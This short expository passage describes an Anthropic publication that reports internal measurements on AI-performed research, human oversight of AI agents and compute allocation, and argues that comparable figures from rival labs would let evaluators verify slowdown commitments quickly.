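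Data from inside AI companies could show sooner than their public models whether the companies have changed their behavior. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company expects these figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down. If its rivals published comparable figures, evaluators could check within weeks of a promise whether computing power had moved from capabilities to other uses.
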